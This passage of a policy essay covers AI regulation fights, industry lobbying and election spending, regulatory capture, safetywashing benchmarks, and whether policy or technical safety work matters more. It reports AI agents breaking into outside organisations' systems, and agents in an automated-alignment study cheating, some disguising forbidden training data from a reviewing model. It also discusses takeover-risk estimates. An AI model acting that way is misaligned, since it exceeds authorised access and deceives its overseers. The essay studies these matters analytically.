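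Bullock was milder and called the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought its rules on auditors' access were better than the FRONTIER Act's, but the draft gave officials much less power to write detailed rules or order an emergency shutdown. It also didn't require auditors to have a government licence, even though developers could pay them directly.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. The draft's damage threshold came from California law, and it would let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally. He said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that didn't limit regulation. He promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its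 Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* answers that there was no need to concede limits on regulation weeks before an election likely to strengthen the supporters of regulation.

Anthropic had also recently been subject to the power it wanted to limit. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model for nearly three weeks. That gave Anthropic a selfish reason to want a judge involved. But the worry about arbitrary shutdowns is also legitimate, and Bullock, who wants stronger federal powers, shares it.

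On 30 November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should "primarily" set a floor for safety rules and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He added that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. The words "primarily" and "in most areas" leave room for some preemption, but his position clearly differs from the leaked draft.

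| Proposal | State rules it would override | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Nearly all AI rules, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, unlicensed auditors, a court-ordered halt |
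| Rewritten FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only weaker rules | Broader incident reports, audits of recursive self-improvement |

Democrats had won both houses of Congress by the time Amodei wrote his essay, and most of them resist preemption, so he risked little by asking for a floor. But he had also opposed the 2025 ban, when Republicans controlled both houses. The leaked draft looks like a compromise meant to win Republican votes, and Anthropic gave up a lot in it.

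### Money in the 2026 elections

In 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000. Each had spent less than $300,000 the year before. Meta reported about $24 million for all its interests, not just AI. These sums are small compared with what AI donors put into the 2026 elections, largely through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate.

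Leading the Future wants light federal rules that replace state ones. Its largest donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First supports stricter oversight, and Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races.

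| Network | Raised | Spent on the midterms | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | $80 million | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Its clearest victory was over Bores, who lost a congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. The victory also hurt Leading the Future, because many OpenAI employees objected and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

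In November, Leading the Future lost a Senate race in South Carolina after spending more than $4.1 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI Act. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so some of these candidates might have won without the money. Both networks had also focused on the primaries, spending $50.7 million on them, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

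Other political spending from the AI industry is harder to connect to AI policy. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, mostly to support a much broader political agenda. Meta put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes.

Donations don't guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules. But opponents of regulation need less support than its advocates. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and Trump could veto any that pass.

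### Would slowdown rules create a cartel?

Regulatory capture occurs when officials write or enforce rules to serve the firms that those rules should restrain. The economist George Stigler's classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few firms each have a lot to gain, so they organise, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight back. One of the most valuable benefits is keeping out newcomers. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

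The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this reasoning to pacing. If nobody may go faster, the leading developers can spend less on training without fear that a rival will overtake them. The article also argues that new companies would struggle to pay for compliance, and cheap open-weight models might disappear. It compares embedded evaluators with the published freight rates that helped railway cartels catch members who secretly offered discounts, and objects that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

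The railway comparison is a good one because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to see each other's progress to sustain a slowdown, and a cartel needs the same information to sustain high prices. Gan's common rule also maximises the developers' expected joint earnings. A company could therefore ask for the same law whether it feared a catastrophe or wanted less competition.

But the proposals do little to keep newcomers out. Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it trains with more than 10²⁵ operations and is also large, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion. A start-up could grow very large before it had to comply. A capability threshold would restrict the leader first and give everyone else time to catch up. Amodei's support for chip controls fits Stigler's theory better, because they directly hold back Chinese companies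 that sell cheaper models.

Rules for an unpopular industry also don't fit the usual pattern of capture. In Stigler's account, firms succeed because the public isn't paying attention. The political scientist James Q. Wilson described the opposite case, in which a few firms bear the cost of a rule and everyone else benefits. Such rules can pass when a scandal or a determined campaigner draws public attention, as happened with car safety in the 1960s. Two-thirds of voters in November's NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician who helped AI companies form a cartel would be taking a risk. The industry is also divided, and some of its richest donors have paid to stop strict rules rather than to obtain them.

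This reply is strongest while Congress is debating a bill. It is weaker years later, when an agency may be deciding who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as a "much more capable" model, and few people outside the companies will be paying attention. So far, companies have mostly used their influence to weaken rules. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and the RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and neither change kept a competitor out of the market.

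### Telling self-interest from concern

A company's motives are easier to judge when it asks for a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals, keeps asking after its market position changes, and tells legislators in private what it says in public. General support for regulation is weak evidence of a company's motives.

Anthropic's record is mixed by these standards. It opposed the 2025 ban while larger companies were lobbying for the ban, and could have saved money by staying quiet. But its private draft was weaker than its public framework, partly in ways that protected the company. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and then, in August 2026, asked California to strengthen SB 53. The break-in at Hugging Face may have changed the minds of OpenAI's leaders, but it also gave them a reason to look responsible. Musk supported SB 1047 when xAI was well behind OpenAI, and a rule that restrained the leading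 companies might have suited him.

The text that companies send to legislators would be better evidence. Federal disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on and its total spending, but not the clauses it tried to change. If developers published every draft and proposed amendment, outsiders could see who had asked to remove an audit requirement or raise a damage threshold. The rewritten FRONTIER Act would be a useful test for Anthropic, because it would leave stricter state laws in force and require audits of the research that the company uses to stay ahead of competitors.

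## Does lobbying against restrictions undermine alignment research?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all fund alignment research, and all three opposed California's SB 1047. Lobbying could reduce the good that their researchers' discoveries do, even though it doesn't change what they discover. If it blocks a law, safeguards may stay optional, and careful developers may keep paying for precautions that their rivals skip. Lobbyists may also cite published research as proof that no law is needed, and researchers who dislike their employer's politics may leave or lose influence.

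### Five developers and one method

A safeguard can reduce total risk much more if every developer uses it, as an invented example shows. Suppose five developers each have a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The total risk, meaning the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5 percent. One developer discovers a method that halves its risk to 2 percent. If nobody else uses the method, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.96⁴, or 16.8 percent. If a law makes all five use it, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent.

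The company's own use of the method lowers the total by 1.7 percentage points, and a mandate would lower it by another 7.2. Lobbying that cuts the chance of a mandate by about 24 percentage points therefore cancels the gain from the company's own use, because 24 percent of 7.2 is 1.7. If the mandate was likely, a smaller cut would cancel the gain, because the law would have made the company use the method anyway. For example, if the mandate had an even chance of passing, a cut of 12 points would be enough.

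Lobbying against a restriction adds little risk if the restriction was unlikely to become law anyway. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably pass the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. If those obstacles leave a strong federal mandate with a 10 percent chance of becoming law, a company that eliminated that chance would add only 0.7 points to the expected risk.

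Nobody has measured how much any company's lobbying has changed such odds. The Senate rejected the 2025 ban on state AI laws almost unanimously, despite the companies' lobbying. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). But SB 53 and the RAISE Act were both weakened before they became law. Industry pressure seems to have changed what laws require more often than it has stopped them from passing, though SB 1047 may be an exception.

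### Optional safeguards and who pays for them

The clearest example of an optional safeguard is a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. Anthropic has used one since mid-2025. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He writes that some other companies have classifiers too, but not all, and nothing requires a company to keep one. He fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove their classifiers to save money.

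A developer that intends to keep its classifier has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay for one too. Opposition will probably come mainly from companies that would have to start paying. Amodei claims that "it's the least responsible players who advocate most strongly against regulation", but he is describing his competitors, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat.

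The closest documented example of a developer abandoning a safety measure because of cost is Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge. No developer is known to have removed a classifier to save money. Lobbyists are also not known to have had a particular alignment method taken out of a bill, because the bills they weakened dealt mostly with safety plans, audits, incident reports and liability.

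There is better evidence that companies adopt optional safeguards unevenly. In 2023 the White House asked 16 AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* reports that two years later, researchers found an average compliance score of 52 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on securing their model weights. The researchers relied on public disclosures, so a company could have scored zero if it protected its weights but published nothing about it.

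### Research as an argument against laws

If a company published a successful alignment method, its lobbyists could tell legislators that the problem was being solved without legislation. There is no documented instance of this. In the nearest case, Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, was defending the company's conduct rather than citing a research result. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a forum post that collects companies' positions, quotes him as saying that companies like his had "gotten pretty comfortable with how we're deploying this stuff in a responsible way".

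The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely learn what lobbyists tell legislators in private. The post's author has the impression that companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public.

In public, company leaders have used their own findings to argue for stricter rules. Anthropic had for years asked for little more than transparency, but in June 2026 Amodei cited the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview when he called for mandatory testing. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements in September, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. However, these findings were about dangers. A method that appeared to make models safe would be more useful to a lobbyist opposing a law, so this problem could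 still arise if alignment research goes well.

### Researchers and their employers' politics

Several researchers have resigned publicly, but none of those described here gave lobbying as a reason. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because of the race to superintelligence. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster and cheaper AI chips at Google, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers earlier departures from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the researchers cited advertising and company values.

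At OpenAI, the dispute over Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future seems to have increased researchers' influence. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, and to groups that supported him. Brockman later dropped his plan for a second donation.

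Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation and work with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and a California bill on independent auditors. But it announced its support for the California bill at about the time the governor's office said he had signed it, so the announcement probably made little difference. Researchers may also be claiming too much credit. Curi reports that executives were also responding to a public backlash and had begun trying to shape rules they considered inevitable.

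The researchers have power because they are scarce. The most sought-after can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep them. Other employees are easier to replace. On 1 October OpenAI fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi interprets as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage current staff from discussing existential risk. If he is right, some researchers have less influence than the public arguments suggest, although this pressure may be unrelated to lobbying.

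### Safetywashing

The five-developer example assumes that the company's research makes its models safer. But some work that companies and academics present as safety research may mostly track general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing" in their paper of the same name.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

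| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

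The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to distinguish from capability tests. A developer could train a larger model, score higher on both and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work. The benchmarks with negative correlations are more useful for judging safety research, because capability gains alone don't explain an improvement on them.

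In the example, a safetywashed method would add no protection, since every developer would get the same improvement by building a more capable model. The company's own use of the method would gain nothing instead of 1.7 points, so nothing would offset the loss from any lobbying against a useful rule.

Later work suggests that the link with capability depends heavily on how researchers measure safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The benchmark's main score had a correlation of 76 percent with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 16 percent. The main score is also seriously flawed, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models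 tested.

Wang and colleagues also found that three safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company could look safe or unsafe depending on which benchmark it reported. Their samples are small. The 16 percent figure comes from 20 models and was 85 percent among the first nine.

Studies of model size don't show a general trend either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no overall relationship between the size of open models and their resistance to attacks. Larger models did better in Google's Gemma family, but worse in the Llama and Qwen families. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a family of image-reading models in which one fault fell from 27.5 to 4.7 percent as size increased, while sycophancy rose from 72 to 95 percent. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss all company alignment research as safetywashing, or to accept a single improved score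 as progress.

### Insincere publicity

People also accuse companies of saying they want regulation while working against it. That accusation is about honesty and is separate from safetywashing, which is a measurement problem. A sincere researcher can choose a benchmark that mostly measures capability, and a company with misleading lobbyists can still publish excellent research.

Brockman signed the White House Accord, but he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the donation was personal. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but was lobbying against a minor safety provision 15 months later.

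Such contradictions are a reason to distrust a company's political statements, but they aren't evidence about whether its alignment methods work. Other researchers can test those methods if the company publishes enough detail.

### The case for companies that do both

Some rules would do more harm than good. Amodei warns of "safety theater", in which a law imposes tests that take a lot of time without making anything safer. In the example, such a law would leave the total risk at 16.8 percent, or raise it if the paperwork took researchers away from better work, so a company that opposed it would do no harm.

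The defence is much weaker if the law requires a method that works. Suppose the method originally cut a developer's risk by 50 percent, but compliance work makes it less effective for everyone. A mandate would still be better than leaving the method to one company as long as it cut each developer's risk by more than about 10 percent. The company would therefore be right to oppose the law only if compliance work destroyed at least about four-fifths of the benefit. That could happen if legislators required a particular technique shortly before researchers found a better one, so a mandate should set the result a developer must achieve and leave the method open.

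Companies also object to the cost of following different state laws. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a three-year bar on certain state AI laws and a federal requirement that frontier developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks. Ordinary liability law would still apply. In the example, disclosure would leave the total at 16.8 percent unless publicity or the fear of lawsuits persuaded other developers to adopt the method. A federal law that required everyone to use it would lower the total to 9.6 percent and avoid duplicate paperwork. The cost of conflicting laws is therefore a good reason to adopt a strong federal standard, but a poor reason to block state laws without one.

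Publication is a better defence because any developer can use a published method, whatever its authors lobby for. The table shows how the example changes if other developers adopt the method voluntarily.

| Developers using the method | Total risk | Further reduction from a mandate | Cut in the chance of a mandate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% | 7.2 points | 24 points |
| 2 | 15.0% | 5.4 points | 63 points |
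| 3 | 13.3% | 3.7 points | No cut is large enough |
| 4 | 11.5% | 1.8 points | No cut is large enough |

If publication persuades two other developers to use the method, the developer that published it has done more good than its lobbying could undo. But the table assigns every developer the same risk. Suppose four careful developers each carry a 2 percent risk and a careless one carries 12 percent, for a total of 18.8 percent. The total falls by 3.4 percentage points if the four careful developers adopt the method, and by another 5.8 if the careless one then does. The careless developer is also the least likely to adopt a costly method voluntarily, so publication can't fully replace a law.

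Finally, alignment research costs money, which companies earn by selling AI. If nobody else would have invented the method, a company that invents it and then defeats the mandate still leaves the total at 16.8 percent instead of 18.5, though its research does much less good than it could have. But a rule that binds every developer would rarely cost a company so much that it had to stop its research. For instance, a safeguard that adds 5 percent to running costs is easier to afford if rivals have to pay for it too.

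The same revenue pays for capability research, which may push rivals to hurry. In the example, the company's 1.7-point gain disappears if the added competition raises every developer's underlying risk from 4 to about 4.4 percent. Nobody can measure such a small change in the real industry, so the revenue defence is hard to prove or disprove.

### Which lobbying does the most damage?

The argument that lobbying undermines alignment research is strongest when companies lobby for a broad ban on state rules with no federal rules in return. The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from requiring existing safeguards or any that researchers discovered during the following decade. A company that funded alignment research while supporting that ban was helping to prevent states from requiring developers to use the results.

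Lobbying against outside audits does less damage directly, because an audit doesn't make a developer adopt a better method. But a mandate has little effect if nobody checks compliance, so blocking audits could make a later mandate much weaker. The harm is smallest when a company opposes an untested requirement and offers a workable alternative, or asks to exempt small firms that don't train frontier models.

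Where lobbying does undermine alignment research, it does so by limiting how many developers use the results. None of this shows that lobbying has stopped or corrupted any particular piece of research. The same arithmetic counts in favour of companies that lobby for good rules. In the example, a company that raised the chance of a mandate by 24 percentage points would reduce the risk as much as it did by using the method itself.

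## Is non-technical work worth doing beside technical research?

Blocking a law can keep a good safety method from spreading. That matters less if researchers can't find such methods in time, or if the methods would spread without a law. People who worry about catastrophe disagree about how likely each of these is, so they also disagree about where to put their effort.

### Policy first, both together, or research first

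MIRI, the nonprofit behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, began as a technical research group. In 2023 it put policy first, according to MIRI (2024). Its main aim is now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It still does some research, but has become less hopeful that alignment work can succeed unless policy gives it more time. The version posted on LessWrong, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, calls it "very unlikely" that the field will advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

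Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spent about a decade on the technical problem before giving up on that approach, according to Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026). His best argument is that people usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, and nobody would survive to learn from a failed superintelligence. He thinks today's models are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Tests on them therefore can't show what a model would do if it could succeed. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) reports that Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 percent and wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI while researchers continue with specialised systems, such as those for cancer research.

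Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared four strategies and preferred a halt. The forum post *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* notes that a halt depends on the fewest conditions, but a plan with few conditions can still be the least likely to work. A plan that needs five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance, has a 33 percent chance of meeting them all, which is better than a plan that needs one condition with a 10 percent chance. MIRI staff have called their policy proposals a long shot.

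A commenter on the LessWrong version thinks researchers could solve alignment within ten years. He estimates that only 10 to 20 people have tried original approaches and that many of them think alike, so he considers their lack of success weak evidence of how hard the problem is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than he used to be. He writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that the problem now seems to have distinct parts, and that he has some sense of how people could solve each one.

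Amodei wants both technical and non-technical work. He rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and writes in his November essay that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this view, since OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings and could have acted on them. In his September essay, Amodei writes that he didn't support a slowdown earlier because models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

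Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. Soares's objection also applies, because a careful developer still has to know which mistakes to avoid.

Few people say outright that only technical progress counts. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, came close to saying so in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that alignment improves when researchers test methods on capable models and fix what goes wrong, so a pause would take away the feedback they need most. She also expected a pause to push development into less careful countries.

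The best argument for putting technical research first is that no law can require a safeguard that nobody has invented, and a useful method can spread without a law. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people preferred in comparisons. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and the major developers adopted it because it made chatbots more useful.

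That example also shows the argument's limits, because safeguards that customers don't want may not spread so easily. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, another company or country could rush ahead without it.

### Tests for the rules, time for the research

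Capability thresholds and required safety tests are only as reliable as the measurements they use. After Claude broke into three outside organisations, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. A law requiring Claude to pass those audits would not have stopped its release.

Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour. One is a faulty hacking exercise that a model can solve only by attacking something outside the permitted targets. Researchers had to understand the failure before they could write the test, and a regulator could not have written it for them. Anthropic says finding the most worrying behaviours before release is still difficult.

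A law can attach consequences to failing a test. Amodei's proposals, for example, would let the authorities stop a model that failed. Major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, and Mowshowitz worries that a legal duty to test would change little without some way to enforce the results.

Waiting for better measurements before making any rules could mean going without rules for decades, because the research could take that long. Karnofsky also thinks premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, so he recommends that policymakers leave room for companies to revise their safety practices quickly. He suggests that critics look less at how rigorous a framework is and more at how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. But a revision can weaken a framework, as Anthropic's did when it dropped the pause pledge,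 so outsiders also need to check whether each change is an improvement.

Technical research in turn depends on policy, which can give researchers time and get developers to use their results. A discovery does much less good if it comes after a catastrophe or if the least careful developer ignores it.

### Greenblatt's plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July break-in, has tried to estimate how much political will matters. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025) describes what people could do about misaligned AI at different levels of political will, and also includes a Plan E for a world with almost none.

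| Plan | What people are willing to do | Chance of this situation | Chance of AI takeover in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments make a strong international agreement that allows a slowdown of about ten years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government makes extending its companies' lead a top priority, which gives one to three years for safety | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends much of a lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% |
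| D | The leading company does little, but 10 to 30 employees work on the danger with about 3% of its computing power | 45% | 45% |
| E | Hardly anyone at the leading company works on the danger | 15% | 75% |

Greenblatt estimated how much risk would remain in each situation by considering how much time and effort would be available and what he would do with them. His estimates are one researcher's judgement, not calculations from data or a formula, and Soares, Amodei and Belrose would each give very different numbers.

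Weighting each risk by the chance of its situation gives an overall risk of about 38 percent. Plan D accounts for more than half of it. Moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, while moving from Plan C to Plan A lowers it by only another 13. On these numbers, persuading one leading company to use its lead for safety would reduce risk more than adding a treaty afterwards.

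On the table's figures, campaigners or employees who shifted 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would reduce the overall risk by 2.5 points. Researchers would achieve about the same if they found methods that cut the risk in both situations by a tenth. So Greenblatt's estimates don't show that technical or non-technical work is better in general. That depends on which of those two changes is easier to bring about.

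Such calculations probably exaggerate what a campaign can achieve, because the situations they compare differ in more than political will. For example, governments might sign a strong treaty only after a frightening accident, and by then people would also know more about the danger. A campaign that won the same treaty without the accident might not lower the risk to 7 percent.

Greenblatt published the estimates in October 2025, before Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Those decisions look more like Plan C than Plan D. But Plan C requires a company to give up much of its lead when the most dangerous systems arrive, and nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would do that.

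### Can AI do the alignment research?

AI may soon do much of the technical work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they already help people build the next models. That August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a partly encouraging answer in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study they did in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known faults in small open-weight models.

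The faults were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It posted the score to a shared forum, where the other agents could build on the method.

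Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. For each fault, they combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. They kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to check that the improvement was general. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities didn't count.

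The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20 percent. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

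Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again after each score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. A fairer comparison would let people run experiments for the same 48 hours.

Even so, an agent cost far less to run, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, and the training chips cost extra.

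The fixes may have had side effects. The models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for damaged abilities didn't reject these methods because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the agents that cheated retested the same method hoping for a lucky score, but a few tried to disguise forbidden training data from the model that reviewed their code. None of the methods reported as the best involved cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could tamper with the scoring itself.

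A smaller test is closer to what a frontier developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit score itself.

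### What becomes scarce when research is cheap?

If agents can do in a weekend what a team did in months, calendar time and developers' willingness to use the results may become the limits on safety. Suppose an alignment project needs ten weeks of people's work and ten weeks of training runs and tests that can't be sped up. Even if agents did the people's work instantly, the project would still take ten weeks. Chen and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

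The same agents can also do capability research, where feedback is often easier to get. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. Using agents for both kinds of research wouldn't give safety researchers more time before the next dangerous model.

For faults that people can already measure, time and willingness are probably becoming scarcer than labour. This is less clear for the problems that worry MIRI most, because an AI agent has nothing to optimise without a benchmark. Someone still has to work out what a deceptive superintelligence would look like and how to test for it. If that is the main obstacle, progress is still limited by a shortage of good ideas from people, and a slowdown helps only if somebody uses the time to find them.

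An experiment could help settle this. One team would hide an unfamiliar fault in a large model, and automated researchers would have to find and fix it without a benchmark. If they did so within days, and the fix survived further reinforcement learning, calendar time would matter less than it seems to now. If the fix disappeared during that training, expert labour would still be scarce. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes would survive further reinforcement learning.

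The claim about willingness would be wrong if developers, without laws or public pressure, quickly adopted effective but costly methods that their customers didn't ask for. Developers' uneven use of classifiers against biological weapons suggests they don't, though cheaper methods might spread more easily.

### How many people do each kind of work?

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work. These rough estimates come from lists of organisations and are now a year old, but nobody publishes a reliable current count.

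A single company can noticeably change such totals. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff alone equals about a sixth of McAleese's technical total, although some of them will work on security, which he may not have counted. According to Mynavi News, the transfer followed an earlier move of dozens.

Funding is harder to compare, because the companies with the largest technical budgets don't publish them, and figures from a few organisations don't show how the whole field divides its money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, has raised more than $30 million and plans to grow from 15 to over 30 technical researchers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Part of the money will pay for a new governance division, so the sum covers both technical and non-technical work. MIRI sought $6 million in its December 2025 fundraiser and received $3.4 million, including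 matching funds. Public First raised far more than either, $80 million, for the 2026 elections.

### How non-technical work can backfire

A failed experiment usually costs its researchers time and money. A failed campaign can leave the world less safe than before.

**Talk of a race can speed one up.** Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). If leaders describe AI as a contest that one country must win, others may conclude that they have to compete and that cooperation is naive, which can start a race even if nobody was racing before.

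In the 1960 presidential campaign, for example, John F. Kennedy claimed that there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, yet the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons to build them, so the mistaken claim was at most part of the cause.

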